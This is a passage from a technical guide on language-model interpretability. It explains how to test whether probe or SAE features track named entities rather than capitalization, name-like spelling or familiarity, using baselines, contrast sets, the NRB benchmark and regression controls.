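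In *Bank of England*, the place comes last, so the model has already processed *Bank of* when it processes *England*. Its activations on *England* could therefore differ from those in *rain in England*. If an organisation feature and a place feature are both active on *England*, the activations contain both readings. Names that end with the place are therefore a more informative test than names that begin with it, and it makes sense to report the two groups separately.

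A model can represent something about the outer entity before that entity is complete. After *Bank of*, an organisation is very likely, even if the next word is *Scotland*. After *New York*, an organisation is only one possibility. As with end labels, an organisation feature that is active at *York* may just reflect the model's prediction of the next word. Researchers can test this by checking whether the feature's activation rises with the model's probability for continuations such as *University*.

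Very few probing studies from 2025 and 2026 deal with nested entities. Morand and colleagues studied how models represent multi-token names, but not whether a model represents an inner and an outer name at the same time. ToMMeR comes closest because it can propose overlapping spans. Morand and colleagues report that it found 95.7% of the annotated entities in GENIA. About 9.7% of the entities in a similar version of GENIA are nested, so even if every entity ToMMeR missed was nested, it would still have found more than half of the nested ones. However, ToMMeR also proposed nearly four spans for every annotated entity, so some of these matches may be due to the large number of guesses.

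ToMMeR's predictions also differed somewhat between left-to-right models and models like BERT, which read in both directions. Morand and colleagues suggest that BERT-like models may suppress overlapping spans because they have access to the whole name from the start. Testing this hypothesis would require separate scores for inner and outer entities.

### Choosing a method

The best default is to save every span with its type and create one binary signal per type, marking a token 1 if any entity of that type covers it. *England* is then marked as both a place and part of an organisation, and the feature's score doesn't depend on which entity is outermost. Recall should be reported separately for nested and standalone entities, because a feature can score high overall and still miss most nested places.

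If the corpus has flat annotations, the safest adjustment when scoring a signal for one entity type is to set tokens inside multi-word names of other types to IGNORE. One-word names like *Barclays* can stay, because they can't contain a nested name. But this adjustment also hides real errors, such as a place feature that is active on *Bank*. Labelling a sample of the ignored tokens by hand shows how common these errors are.

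Other methods suit narrower purposes. Outermost-only labels are adequate for an "any entity" signal and necessary for comparing results with published scores on flat corpora. Layers are worth the extra work when the hypothesis is about the boundaries of entities nested inside others of the same type. A depth count suits a study of nesting itself, provided the study compares only tokens inside names. Joined labels are mainly useful for training one tagger to recover the full structure.

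## Why a match with entity labels may reflect capitalization or name-likeness

Suppose a feature is active on *England*, both in *Bank of England* and in *rain in England*. It may represent a place, or it may respond to the capital letter, to proper nouns in general, or to a word that was common in the model's training data. English names tend to have all of these properties, so a feature for any one of them will match an entity signal fairly well.

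### The score to beat

In the Bank of England sentence, the capital-letter feature has an F1 of 0.80 and a φ of 0.60 against the organisation signal, and a φ of 0.655 against the begin signal. Half of that sentence consists of names, so a longer text gives a more realistic baseline. Suppose 1,000 of a text's 10,000 tokens are in names, and 900 of those tokens and 600 of the other 9,000 start with a capital letter. The capital-letter feature then has a precision of 900/1,500 = 0.60, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.72, and

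φ = (900 × 8,400 − 600 × 100) / √(1,500 × 8,500 × 1,000 × 9,000) = 0.70

Its AUROC is 0.92, which would look impressive in a paper about entity features.

A feature that responds to capitals everywhere except at the start of a sentence matches the labels even better. Suppose that 400 of the 600 capitalized tokens outside names are at the start of a sentence, as are 50 of the 900 capitalized tokens in names. The feature then has 850 true positives and 200 false positives, so its F1 is 0.83 and its φ is 0.81. Language models have the information needed to compute such a feature. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) found SAE units in Gemma 2 2B, mostly in the first ten layers, that track the distance from the last full stop. A probe or a later layer could combine this distance with capitalization.

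The baseline also depends on the text. With 180 capitalized tokens outside names, as in the example in the section on silver labels, the capital-letter feature's F1 is 0.87. German capitalizes all nouns, so a German text might have 2,000 such tokens, and F1 would be 0.46. Researchers should therefore calculate the baseline on the text they are studying, with the same tokens and the same signal.

### Four properties that accompany names

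A match could come from capitalization, proper-noun status (a grammatical category), name-like spelling (such as a typical surname ending), or familiarity, which here means that the model has learned something about the name. Spelling and familiarity together make up name-likeness. Any of these properties can occur without an entity or be missing from one. The examples below use the CoNLL-2003 types.

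| Property | Present outside an entity | Missing from an entity |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letter | *Yesterday* at the start of a sentence | *of* in *Bank of England* |
| Proper noun | *Monday* | *Italian*, which is an adjective |
| Name-like spelling | *bill* in *pay the bill* | *12 Angry Men* |
| Familiarity | *kitchen* | *Wilson Brown*, an invented athlete |

Under the OntoNotes types, a feature that responds to *Yesterday* and *Monday* would gain true positives, because both are dates.

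### Why next-word prediction favours these properties

All four properties help a language model predict the next token. The word *of* is more likely after *Bank* than after *bank*, and a word in all capitals suggests a headline, where the next word will probably be in capitals too. A proper noun often ends a noun phrase, so a verb or *'s* may follow. Name-like spelling helps with names that were rare or absent in training, since an ending like *-berg* suggests a surname. Familiarity with a name determines how specific the prediction can be. After *LeBron James was born in*, a model that has learned the fact can predict *Akron*, but after an unknown name it can only predict cities in general.

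Next-token prediction does not reward a model for reproducing an annotator's list of types. Grouping nationalities with events, as the miscellaneous class of CoNLL-2003 does, helps little with prediction because different words follow them. The distinction between people and places is more useful because it affects which verbs and pronouns are likely to come next. A model may therefore represent some of the annotators' types without representing the whole scheme.

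### What clustering BERT's activations revealed

Dalvi and colleagues clustered BERT's activations without using labels. They took about 210,000 word occurrences from news text, leaving out function words and very common words, and formed 1,000 clusters at each layer. They counted a cluster as a match for a label if at least 90% of its words had that label. In the last layer, 229 clusters matched a capitalization class and 297 matched a part of speech, but only 96 matched a semantic tag, one of a set of categories that includes "person".

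Clusters with uniform capitalization were more than twice as common as clusters with a uniform semantic tag, so a researcher who picks a cluster containing names has good reason to check the capitals first. These counts don't show that BERT groups names by capitalization, though, because a cluster of athletes' surnames would match "title case" even if BERT had grouped them by sport. The semantic tags also came from a trained classifier, whose mistakes could push a semantically consistent cluster below the 90% threshold.

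The name clusters were often much narrower than NER types. Baseball players, soccer players and places in Germany each had their own cluster. Another cluster contained city names in capitals at the start of a sentence, which are probably the datelines of news stories. A feature for that cluster would combine entity type, capitalization and position, and would miss most other mentions of the same cities.

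Some clusters seemed to follow the form of a name more than its context. In a list of booked footballers, *Dzagoev, Schennikov, Musa, Akinfeev*, BERT's activation for *Musa* belonged to a cluster of names associated with the Arab world. In a preliminary experiment, Dalvi and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of neurons that could identify a category, and they needed 74 for the "person" tag but only 19 for a cluster they had labeled as Muslim names. The two categories came from different datasets, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a narrow group of similar names can be easier to find in a model than the general type an annotator would use.

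### Units for content words, proper nouns and name endings

Sun and colleagues compared SAE units with parts of speech on about 200,000 tokens, focusing on units active on more than 10% of tokens. Many early-layer units best matched a broad class of "meaningful words" (nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). Whether a token belonged to this class predicted whether such a unit was active on it, with an AUC of about 0.8.

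A feature that responds to content words can look like a weak entity feature. If the feature is active on 900 of the 1,000 name tokens in the example text and on 4,500 of the other 9,000, its AUROC against the entity signal is 0.70. Its F1 is only 0.28, so reporting both scores would expose the problem.

Sun and colleagues also show a layer-3 unit that is active selectively on proper nouns, and a layer-2 unit that is active on proper nouns and on function words like *the* and *in*. The evidence for both units consists of example passages, so it is less secure than the result for content words. In the Bank of England sentence, a feature with the layer-2 unit's pattern would be active on all five name tokens, including *of*, and on one other token, *the*. Its F1 would be 0.91, well above the capital-letter feature's 0.80. In the 10,000-token text, it might also be active on 3,500 function words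 outside names, and its F1 would then be at most 0.36. A high F1 on a single sentence can therefore be misleading.

Descriptions of individual neurons need similar caution. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that a language model described as "names with specific endings like -berg". This description, which suggests that the neuron detects name-like spelling, is at best incomplete. The neuron appears in the paper because it contributed to Llama's answers when the prompt asked for an antonym in Hindi, and the questions were about words like *big* and *cold*, not names. Across 54 prompts in nine languages, the neuron's contribution perfectly separated the Hindi prompts from the rest.

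### Features for names the model recognises

The strongest evidence for one of the four properties concerns familiarity. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between. For each SAE unit, they then calculated a separation score,

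s = (share of known entities on which the unit is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active)

To find units that worked for every type, they ranked units by their lowest score across the four types and excluded any that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores peaked around layer 9.

The best "known" unit was active on *Michael Jordan* and the best "unknown" unit on *Michael Joordan*. The same two units distinguished *12 Angry Men* from *20 Angry Men*. Capital letters can't explain these differences, and *Joordan* still looks like a surname, so name-like spelling is an unlikely explanation too. On the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" units were active more often and the "known" units less often, as expected.

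A feature that responds only to names the model recognises can be mistaken for an entity feature if most of the names in a text are famous. Suppose the feature is active on the last token of every recognised name and nowhere else. In a text where the model recognises 90% of the names, the feature's F1 against the last-token signal is 0.95. In a text about local people and businesses, where the model recognises 30%, F1 falls to 0.46. Testing on both kinds of text, or calculating recall separately for known and unknown names, would show whether the feature responds to all names or only to recognised ones.

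Ferrando and colleagues' two kinds of unit could also be complementary parts of a broader representation. If one kind is active on known names and the other on unknown names, together they might cover most names. Testing this would also require checking ordinary nouns, because the separation score only compares entities with each other.

### Matches that need no training

Even an untrained model can produce high scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 sampled units per SAE, then used it to judge whether marked tokens activated the unit. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the explanations for random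 models scored about as well as those for trained ones. Scores fell to near chance in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random input vector.

The random models in the control did well because an SAE can learn a unit for a single token. Every occurrence of *England* enters the model as the same vector, even when the weights are random. Heap and colleagues found that the random models' units tended to be active on only one or a few distinct tokens. A unit for *England* has nearly perfect precision against a place signal, and its explanation is easy to write, even though the model has learned nothing about places.

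Heap and colleagues did not score units against entity labels, but their method provides two useful baselines for a study that does:

- **Randomise everything.** This measures how well a search can do by finding individual tokens that usually occur in names.
- **Randomise everything except the trained input and output vectors.** These vectors may already encode capitalization, spelling and familiarity, so this measures how much of the match the trained layers in between are needed for.

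The researcher trains an SAE or probe on each version of the model and repeats the whole search for the best feature. If the best feature scores 0.80 in the trained model and 0.75 in a random one, most of the score doesn't depend on what the model learned.

Another sign of learning in Heap and colleagues' results is that a unit's activity is spread more widely over distinct tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not of the random ones. They measure this spread with entropy, H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ, where pₜ is the share of the unit's total activity that falls on token t. A unit that is active only on *England* has an entropy of 0, while one that is equally active on 64 tokens has an entropy of 6. A broad entity feature should have high entropy, but a capital-letter feature does too, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a unit tracks entities.

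Even in a trained model, many SAE units may track surface details. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 units from a standard SAE for a Qwen3.5 model. Only 17.2% passed a test that required a unit to have a stable meaning across documents and its activity not to be explained by a simple surface rule, such as a fixed phrase. For SAEs trained on averages over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, 34.8% of units passed. When the researchers removed cue words like *wait* from text in which a model backtracks in its reasoning, the passage-level SAE still detected 66% of the cases, while the token-level SAEs detected less than 5%.

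Losing the capital letters could have a similar effect on a token-level entity feature, though the study isn't about entities. Passage-level SAEs would not solve the problem, because they give one value per passage and so can't mark which tokens belong to a name.

### How much taggers relied on capitals

Experiments on taggers from 2019 to 2021 show that scores on ordinary text can be misleading. In *ner and pos when nothing is capitalized*, Mayhew, Tsygankova and Roth (2019) trained a tagger on CoNLL-2003 and tested it on normal and lowercased versions of the test set. Its F1 was 92.45 on the normal version and 34.46 on the lowercased one. After training on both kinds of text, the tagger scored 91.67 on the normal version and 89.31 on the lowercased one.

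A tagger trained only on lowercased text scored 89.32. The words and their context therefore contained most of the information needed to find names, and capital letters added about three points. The 58-point drop measures how heavily the original tagger relied on capitals, rather than how much the task requires them.

Bodapati, Yun and Al-Onaizan (2019), in *Robustness to Capitalization Errors in Named Entity Recognition*, tested three kinds of tagger. Kuster, Filipek and Muppirala (2021), in *reproducing "ner and pos when nothing is capitalized"*, repeated Mayhew and colleagues' experiment with their own code. The table shows F1 on CoNLL-2003 for taggers trained on normal text. A BiLSTM is a neural network that reads text in both directions, and ELMo adds word vectors from an early language model.

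| Study | Tagger | Normal text | Lowercased text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhew and colleagues | BiLSTM with ELMo | 92.45 | 34.46 |
| Bodapati and colleagues | BiLSTM with ELMo | 92.0 | 34.8 |
| Bodapati and colleagues | BiLSTM | 90.8 | 0.4 |
| Bodapati and colleagues | Linear model | 89.2 | 57.8 |
| Kuster and colleagues | BiLSTM | 90.63 | 81.47 |

The two plain BiLSTM taggers follow the same published design and perform almost equally well on normal text, but without capitals one is useless and the other loses only nine points. Kuster and colleagues had no firm explanation for the difference. Two features can likewise have the same F1 on normal text but depend on capitals to very different degrees.

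Bodapati and colleagues' BiLSTM also did worse on text written entirely in capitals, where its score fell from 90.8 to 52.3. In the tweet *OHIO IS STUPID I HATE IT*, it failed to mark *OHIO*, although *Ohio* appeared as a place 15 times in its training data.

All these taggers predate current language models, so the exact drops are mainly of historical interest, but the remedy is still relevant to probes. Adding lowercased copies of the training text makes capitals a less reliable shortcut, and Mayhew and colleagues found that it lowered scores on normal text by less than one point. But a probe trained this way is less informative about how the model normally represents names, because half of its training activations come from unusual text.

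### When responding to capitals is legitimate

Capital letters are real evidence of a name, so a good entity detector should use them. When Bodapati and colleagues removed capitals from both training and test text, F1 fell from 90.8 to 85.7 for the BiLSTM and from 92.0 to 89.1 for the version with ELMo. F1 fell further for the German BiLSTM, from 79.5 to 69.8, although German capitalizes ordinary nouns too. In the tweet *Someone come with me to Raging Waters on Monday*, taggers that could use the capitals recognized *Raging Waters* as a place, while the one trained without them missed it.

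Dalvi and colleagues similarly argue that BERT keeps information about capitalization because capitals mark named entities in English. They found that clusters with uniform capitalization were rarest in the lower layers and became more common towards the top. If they are right, the 229 clusters partly reflect entity knowledge.

Bayes' rule shows how an ideal detector would use a capital. In the 10,000-token example, the odds that a random token is in a name are 1 to 9. A capital letter occurs on 90% of name tokens and 6.7% of others, so it multiplies the odds by 13.5. A lowercase letter multiplies them by about 0.107. If other evidence is independent of capitalization, it contributes another factor, k:

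odds of a name = (1/9) × (13.5 or 0.107) × k

The next table gives the resulting probabilities for two invented values of k.

| Word and context | k | With a capital | In lowercase |
|---|---|---|---|
| *England* after *flew to* | 200 | 99.7% | 70% |
| *Yesterday* before *the* | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.01% |

Even an ideal entity detector is less confident about *england* than about *England*, so a weaker response to lowercase names doesn't show that a feature responds only to capital letters. An entity feature should still distinguish *england* from *yesterday*, whereas a pure capital-letter feature would be equally active on *England* and *Yesterday* and inactive on both lowercase words.

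Models also represent more about names than these cues. For example, in the experiment by Sakata and colleagues, Llama-2 7B separated the country *Georgia* from the US state, although the two names are spelled and capitalized the same way.

### Testing whether a feature is more than its cues

The simplest test is to compare names with non-names that share the cue. The next table uses the 10,000-token text and adds an entity feature that is active on 85% of name tokens and 1% of other tokens, regardless of their capitalization or position.

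| | Any capital | Capital not at sentence start | Entity feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, all tokens | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| φ, all tokens | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AUROC, all tokens | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, capitalized tokens | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, capitalized tokens not at sentence start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, lowercase tokens | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

The three features have nearly the same AUROC over all tokens. Among capitalized tokens, the plain capital-letter feature cannot separate names from other words, but the one that takes position into account still scores 0.81. It falls to chance only when sentence-initial words are also excluded. The score on lowercase tokens is informative too, but most lowercase name tokens will be words like *of*, so a low score may just mean that the feature doesn't respond to function words.

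Controlling for every cue this way would leave very few tokens in each group. A regression can handle several cues at once:

log-odds of a name = b₀ + b₁(capital) + b₂(sentence start) + b₃(continuation piece) + b₄(word frequency) + b₅(feature)

An interaction between capitalization and sentence start lets the regression distinguish *Yesterday*, which is usually capitalized only at the start of a sentence, from *England*, which is capitalized anywhere. The researcher fits the regression with and without the feature on one set of documents, then compares the predictions on another. If adding the feature doesn't improve the predictions, the cues already account for the feature's match with the labels.

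The size of the improvement matters more than its statistical significance. In the example, 850 of the 1,050 capitalized tokens away from sentence starts are in names, so the cues alone give an 81% probability that such a token is in a name. That probability rises to 99.7% if the entity feature is active and falls to 39% if it is inactive. Knowing whether a capital-letter feature is active would leave the probability at 81%.

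Adding a proper-noun tag makes the test stricter, perhaps too strict. Proper nouns and names overlap so much that even a true entity feature may add little beyond the tag, and automatic part-of-speech taggers themselves use capital letters, so it is best to report the result with and without the tag. Frequency is only a rough substitute for familiarity, which researchers can measure more directly by asking the model for facts about each name, as Ferrando and colleagues did.

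These tests depend on the combinations that occur in ordinary text, where lowercase names and name-like words that aren't names are rare. Researchers therefore build special test sets such as NRB, a benchmark that checks whether taggers rely on a name's usual type and ignore its context.

Interventions provide a different kind of evidence. Ferrando and colleagues modified the weights of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B so that no part of it could write to the "unknown entity" direction. Refusals to answer questions about unknown entities became much less common. They also amplified ten random SAE directions by the same amount as the chosen ones, to check that the effects of steering didn't come merely from disturbing the model.

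A similar experiment could test an entity feature by removing its direction at names and at capitalized words that aren't names, then measuring how much the model's next-token predictions change in each case. If the feature represents entity status, the predictions should change mainly after names. If they change as much after *Yesterday* as after *England*, capitalization is the more likely explanation, even if the feature matches the entity labels well.

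## Building contrast sets that separate entity status from surface form

On ordinary text, a feature for capitals and a feature for names get similar scores. In a contrast set, the researcher chooses or edits the examples so that some tokens are either capitalized or part of a name, but not both.

### Crossing entity status with capitalization

The basic design has four cells. Only the word in bold is scored.

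| | Capitalized | Lowercase |
|---|---|---|
| Name | *She flew to **England**.* *__England__ borders Scotland.* *Minister Thanks **Brown** After Vote* | *she flew to **england**.* *minister thanks **brown** after vote* |
| Not a name | *__Rain__ delayed the match.* *Shops Sell Less **Brown** Bread* | *the **rain** delayed the match.* *shops sell less **brown** bread* |

CoNLL-2003 headlines such as *SOCCER - FIFA BOSS HAVELANGE STANDS BY WEAH* contain capitalized words that aren't names. Lowercase names occur in social media posts, and lowercasing edited text produces more.

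Suppose each cell has 100 tokens. A feature that is active on every capital letter is active on 100 names and 100 other words, and inactive on the same numbers. Its correlation with entity status is

φ = (100 × 100 − 100 × 100) / √(200 × 200 × 200 × 200) = 0

In the previous section's 10,000-token text, the same feature had a φ of 0.70.

The cells also have to match on sentence position. If all the capitalized names are mid-sentence and all the capitalized non-names are at the start, a feature for mid-sentence capitals is active on 100 names and nothing else, which gives it a φ of 0.58. Putting half of each capitalized cell at the start of sentences lowers φ to 0. Headlines can supply the mid-sentence non-names because they capitalize ordinary words. The cells have to match on style too. If lowercase names come from tweets and lowercase non-names from newspapers, a feature for informal text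 will separate them.

A feature that is active on every capitalized name but no lowercase name also has a φ of 0.58, although it distinguishes *England* from *Rain* perfectly. The share of active tokens in each cell is therefore more informative than φ alone.

*England* and *rain* differ in more than entity status, so a feature that only detects country names would pass this part of the test. *Brown* is a stricter case because the same word appears in all four cells. In a left-to-right model, the context that determines its meaning must come before it, so *Brown resigned* and *Brown bread is cheap* are useless as a pair. The set also needs many such words (*Baker*, *Rose*, *Bill*), because results from 100 sentences containing *Brown* may not hold for other words.

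### Extending the design to name-likeness

To test for name-like spelling and familiarity as well, a researcher can vary the string, the context or both.

A contrast set can use the same string for different types of entity. *Robustness of Demonstration-based Learning Under Limited Data Scenario* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a post office that operated at *Clinton*, which is a place in that sentence but a person in most news stories. Similarly, *Bromwich* can be a rugby player, part of a town's name or part of a football club's name. A "person" feature should be active only for the player, but an "any entity" feature should be active in all three cases, so testing for the latter also requires examples where the string is an ordinary word.

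Contrast sets can use invented words, so that the model can't rely on having seen the word before. In *he met velbrin at the station*, the invented word refers to a person, and in *he poured the velbrin into a jug* it refers to a liquid. Its spelling and tokenization are the same in both. Capitalizing the word in the second sentence would spoil the contrast, because *Velbrin* could then be a brand.

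Real but unfamiliar names are a more natural test. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) tests twelve LLMs on about 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. The surname *Adomite*, for example, resembles the mineral *adamite*. The LLMs had to find the personal information in short texts, five for each name. The best, GPT-5-mini, found 82% of these names, averaged over the five groups, compared with 99.6% of common American first names. GPT-5 found 87% of the names that resemble places but only 12% of those that resemble minerals.

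Newer models will probably do better, since recall generally rose from one model generation to the next. But this benchmark isn't suitable for probing unchanged. Each text was designed to also make sense with a non-human name, so the context often doesn't settle the answer. Human volunteers recognised only 66% of a selection of the harder names as people, and took 40% of the non-human names for people. The main test also contains only human names, so a model that called every unfamiliar word a person would get perfect recall. The list of names is useful, but a contrast set needs clearer contexts and matching non-names.

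### NRB: the same names in unexpected roles

*Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) introduces NRB, the most thorough test of whether taggers use context. NRB stands for name regularity bias, which leads a tagger to label *Obama* a person even in a sentence about the Japanese city of Obama.

They built the test set in four steps:

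1. Take ambiguous terms from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, and collect sentences from the articles those pages link to. The article's subject gives the correct type: person, location or organisation.
2. Run the Stanford tagger, and keep a sentence only if the tagger gets the term's type wrong with a confidence above 0.85.
3. Hide the term and ask a second tagger, which sees only the context, to guess the type. Keep the sentence if this guess is right and leads the next-best type by at least 0.25 in probability.
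4. Have a person check the results. This removed 1.3% of the sentences and left 5,275.

The control set, WTS, has 5,192 sentences with the same terms. Both taggers labeled these terms correctly, but the context-only tagger scored its best guess less than 0.1 above its second. The name's usual type is therefore correct, and the context adds little. A tagger that does badly on WTS handles Wikipedia text poorly in general.

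Ghaddar and colleagues trained five taggers on CoNLL-2003. Three are feature-based, meaning they train a new network on top of vectors from an existing language model. The other two fine-tune BERT itself.

| Tagger | CoNLL test F1 | NRB F1 | WTS F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair vectors + LSTM | 93.0 | 27.6 | 99.6 |
| ELMo vectors + LSTM | 92.5 | 31.7 | 98.2 |
| BERT vectors + LSTM | 91.9 | 38.3 | 98.1 |
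| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 92.2 | 75.5 | 98.7 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 92.9 | 75.6 | 98.5 |

The CoNLL scores differ by about one point, while the NRB scores differ by 48. Guessing at random among the three types would score about 33 on NRB. The Flair tagger does worse than that because the selection favours sentences in which the name suggests the wrong type. NRB scores therefore don't estimate how often taggers make this mistake in ordinary text.

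Scores on both sets show where an improvement comes from. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on five examples of each entity type, then added worked examples to its input, which mostly helped it recognise names in their usual roles. F1 rose from 27.0 to 68.1 on WTS, but only from 15.8 to 29.4 on NRB. With twenty examples of each type, the worked examples still helped on WTS but slightly hurt on NRB.

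### How far NRB carries over to frozen models

The BERT rows are the most relevant to probing. A tagger trained on BERT's existing vectors scored 38, and fine-tuning BERT raised this to 75. The low first score probably reflects the training data more than a lack of information about context in the original activations. In CoNLL-2003, a name's usual type is nearly always correct, so a network can fit nearly all of the training data without using context.

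Ghaddar and colleagues retrained the ELMo tagger with some names masked and with noise added to others, which made the names less reliable as cues. Its NRB score rose from 31.7 to 45.7, while its CoNLL score stayed about the same. The retrained tagger still took its input from ELMo, so ELMo's vectors must have contained usable information about context that the original tagger had ignored. A linear probe trained on CoNLL-2003 can ignore such information too. Before concluding that a frozen model doesn't represent a name's type in context, a researcher should train the probe on data in which names often change type.

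Individual SAE features avoid this problem because they are learned without entity labels. They can still respond to a name's usual type, and NRB can show whether they do.

NRB also tests entity type, not entity status, because every scored word is a capitalized name and the taggers found more than 99.2% of the boundaries. A capital-letter feature would be active on every target. The helpful context can also come after the name, as in *Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture*, and a frozen left-to-right model can't use that context when it processes the name. A fair test would keep only sentences with enough evidence before the name, or take the activations at a later token.

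### Substituting one name for another

Substitution keeps the context and changes the name, the reverse of NRB. *Entity-Switched Datasets* (Agarwal et al., 2020) replaced the people's names in the CoNLL-2003 test set with common names from fifteen populous countries. It swapped full names for full names and surnames for surnames, then scored taggers token by token.

BERT's F1 on person names was 98.2 on the original text. It rose to 99.1 with common American names and fell to 89.8 with Vietnamese ones. It was 92.3 with American names that are also places or ordinary words, such as *Madison* and *Brown*. Precision stayed at about 98 throughout, so nearly all of the loss was in recall. Capitalization can't explain the differences because this version of BERT ignores it. The names themselves must matter, but their familiarity, spelling and tokenization all change together, so these results can't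 separate the effects of each.

Organisations are harder to swap. After *We withdrew money from*, *Bank of America* can't sensibly become *Mayo Clinic*. Agarwal and colleagues therefore sorted organisations into groups such as banks, airlines and newspapers, and swapped only within a group. *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (2021) checked 30 examples per type and judged 93% of the person and place cases valid, but only 87% of the organisation cases. *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2023) matches each replacement to the original name's length, which is worth copying because it keeps the number of words constant.

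*A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2020) replaced names with random strings of words in both the training and test data of the ACE 2005 corpus. For example, *Putin will face re-election* became *the united will face re-election*. BERT's F1 fell from 81.8 to 62.3 when each name always got the same replacement, and to 51.6 when every mention got a different one, so that only context could help.

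They avoided CoNLL-2003 because it marks *Putin* as an entity but not *he*, although the two fit the same contexts. Once the form of the name is removed, the rest of the sentence doesn't show which one the writer used. This affects every contrast set, because named-entity status depends partly on form, and a test that removes every cue of form can leave the correct answer undefined. The problem is less severe in ACE 2005, which also marks pronouns and descriptions.

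An entity's type can also become undefined. Ghaddar and colleagues point out that in *James won the league*, the name is the only clue that the winner is a person and not a team. When they shuffled names across types in CoNLL-2003, their fine-tuned BERT-large scored just 25.5. Even a careful human reader could not avoid some of those errors.

### Changing case and changing language

Lowercasing is the easiest edit, and Mayhew and colleagues showed that it can badly hurt a tagger's performance. But it occasionally changes the meaning. *RockNER* (2021) cites the sentence *he is from us*, in which *us* should be *US*. Such words need a manual check or a context that makes the intended meaning clear.

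Capitalization can also change how much attention a model gives a word. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) changed only the letter case of answers inside longer texts and measured how much attention the answers received. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writing the answer in all capitals raised its share of attention by 2.06 percentage points, and alternating case (*eNgLaNd*) raised it by 2.77. Title case or lowercasing the whole text usually changed it by less than 0.4. All seven non-reasoning language models showed the same general pattern, but attention hardly changed in the two reasoning models.

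Based on these numbers, headlines in title case seem safer than headlines in all capitals, where a feature may be responding to emphasis. The numbers measure attention, not feature activation, so they don't predict how far a feature will shift.

Some languages provide the contrast without editing. German capitalizes all nouns, so capitalized non-names appear mid-sentence. Arabic and Chinese have no capital letters. If a feature tracks names in both English and Arabic, it can't be a capital-letter feature. A feature that tracks names in English but not in Arabic is harder to interpret, because it may respond to capital letters or may just be specific to English.

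Removing or weakening the capitalization cue leaves the other cues in place. Ghaddar and colleagues translated NRB and WTS into seven languages, discarding sentences that changed too much when translated back. In German, a fine-tuned BERT scored 64.0 on NRB and 93.3 on WTS, so it also relied on the type a name usually has.

### What each edit changes besides its target

| Edit | Intended change | Other changes | Useful check |
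|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase the sentence | Capital letters | Number of tokens, style, likelihood, sometimes meaning | Lowercase the non-names too |
| Turn it into a headline | Capitals on ordinary words | Style, grammar, emphasis | Put names in headlines too |
| Swap in an unfamiliar name | Familiarity | Spelling, number of tokens, likelihood, implied nationality | Match length and token count |
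| Swap in an ordinary word | Name-like spelling | Grammar, likelihood, sometimes the correct label | Have people label the result |
| Keep the word, change the context | Entity status or type | Topic, neighbouring words | Use many different contexts |
| Use another language | Writing system | Vocabulary, tokenization, amount of training data | Test the feature on ordinary text in that language first |

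Likelihood here means the probability the model assigns to the text. A lowercase *england* is less likely than *England*, so a feature for surprising tokens would respond to the edit. The researcher can measure this difference by summing −log p over each scored word's tokens, using the model's own next-token probabilities, and then match the cells on that sum or include it in a regression. The cells should also match on token count, because splitting a name into more tokens creates the continuation-piece confound from the section on alignment.

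Perfect matching isn't always possible or even desirable. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes irrelevant cues from necessary ones. The director's name is irrelevant to whether a film review is positive, so it shouldn't affect a good model's prediction. The word *not* doesn't determine a sentence's meaning by itself, but is often needed to judge it. Capitalization can be either kind of cue. It is irrelevant in *she flew to england*, where the word and its context are enough, and close to necessary in *he is from us*. A researcher can fairly expect a feature to be unaffected by capitalization only in sentences like the first.

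Joshi and colleagues also found that the apparent size of a problem depends on how the test set is built. They trained RoBERTa-large to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on pairs that share most of their words even though the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. It got 56.2% right on a purpose-built set and 93.6% on similar pairs from its usual test data. The purpose-built set also required grammar that was rare in training. A contrast set full of headlines and invented words could likewise make a good entity feature look bad, so it helps to report results separately for each way of filling a cell.

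### Controlling for word identity in a regression

The previous section used a regression to control for capitals, position, token pieces and frequency. A stricter version also controls for the word itself:

log-odds of a name = a_w + b₁(capital) + b₂(sentence start) + b₃(feature)

Here a_w is a separate constant for each word w, ignoring case. If *england* is a name every time it appears, its constant fully accounts for this, and the word adds nothing to the estimate of b₃. Only words that are sometimes names and sometimes not, like *brown* and *bill*, help estimate b₃. Ordinary text contains few of them, which is a good reason to run this regression on a contrast set, where 50 such words each appear in all four cells and every word is informative.

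A simpler check for ordinary text is to compare the probe with a lookup table. The table gives each word its most common label in the training data, and gives words that weren't in that data the most common label overall. If the table's F1 is 0.80 and the probe's is 0.82, the probe's score is weak evidence that the activations represent anything beyond word identity.

### Holding out names

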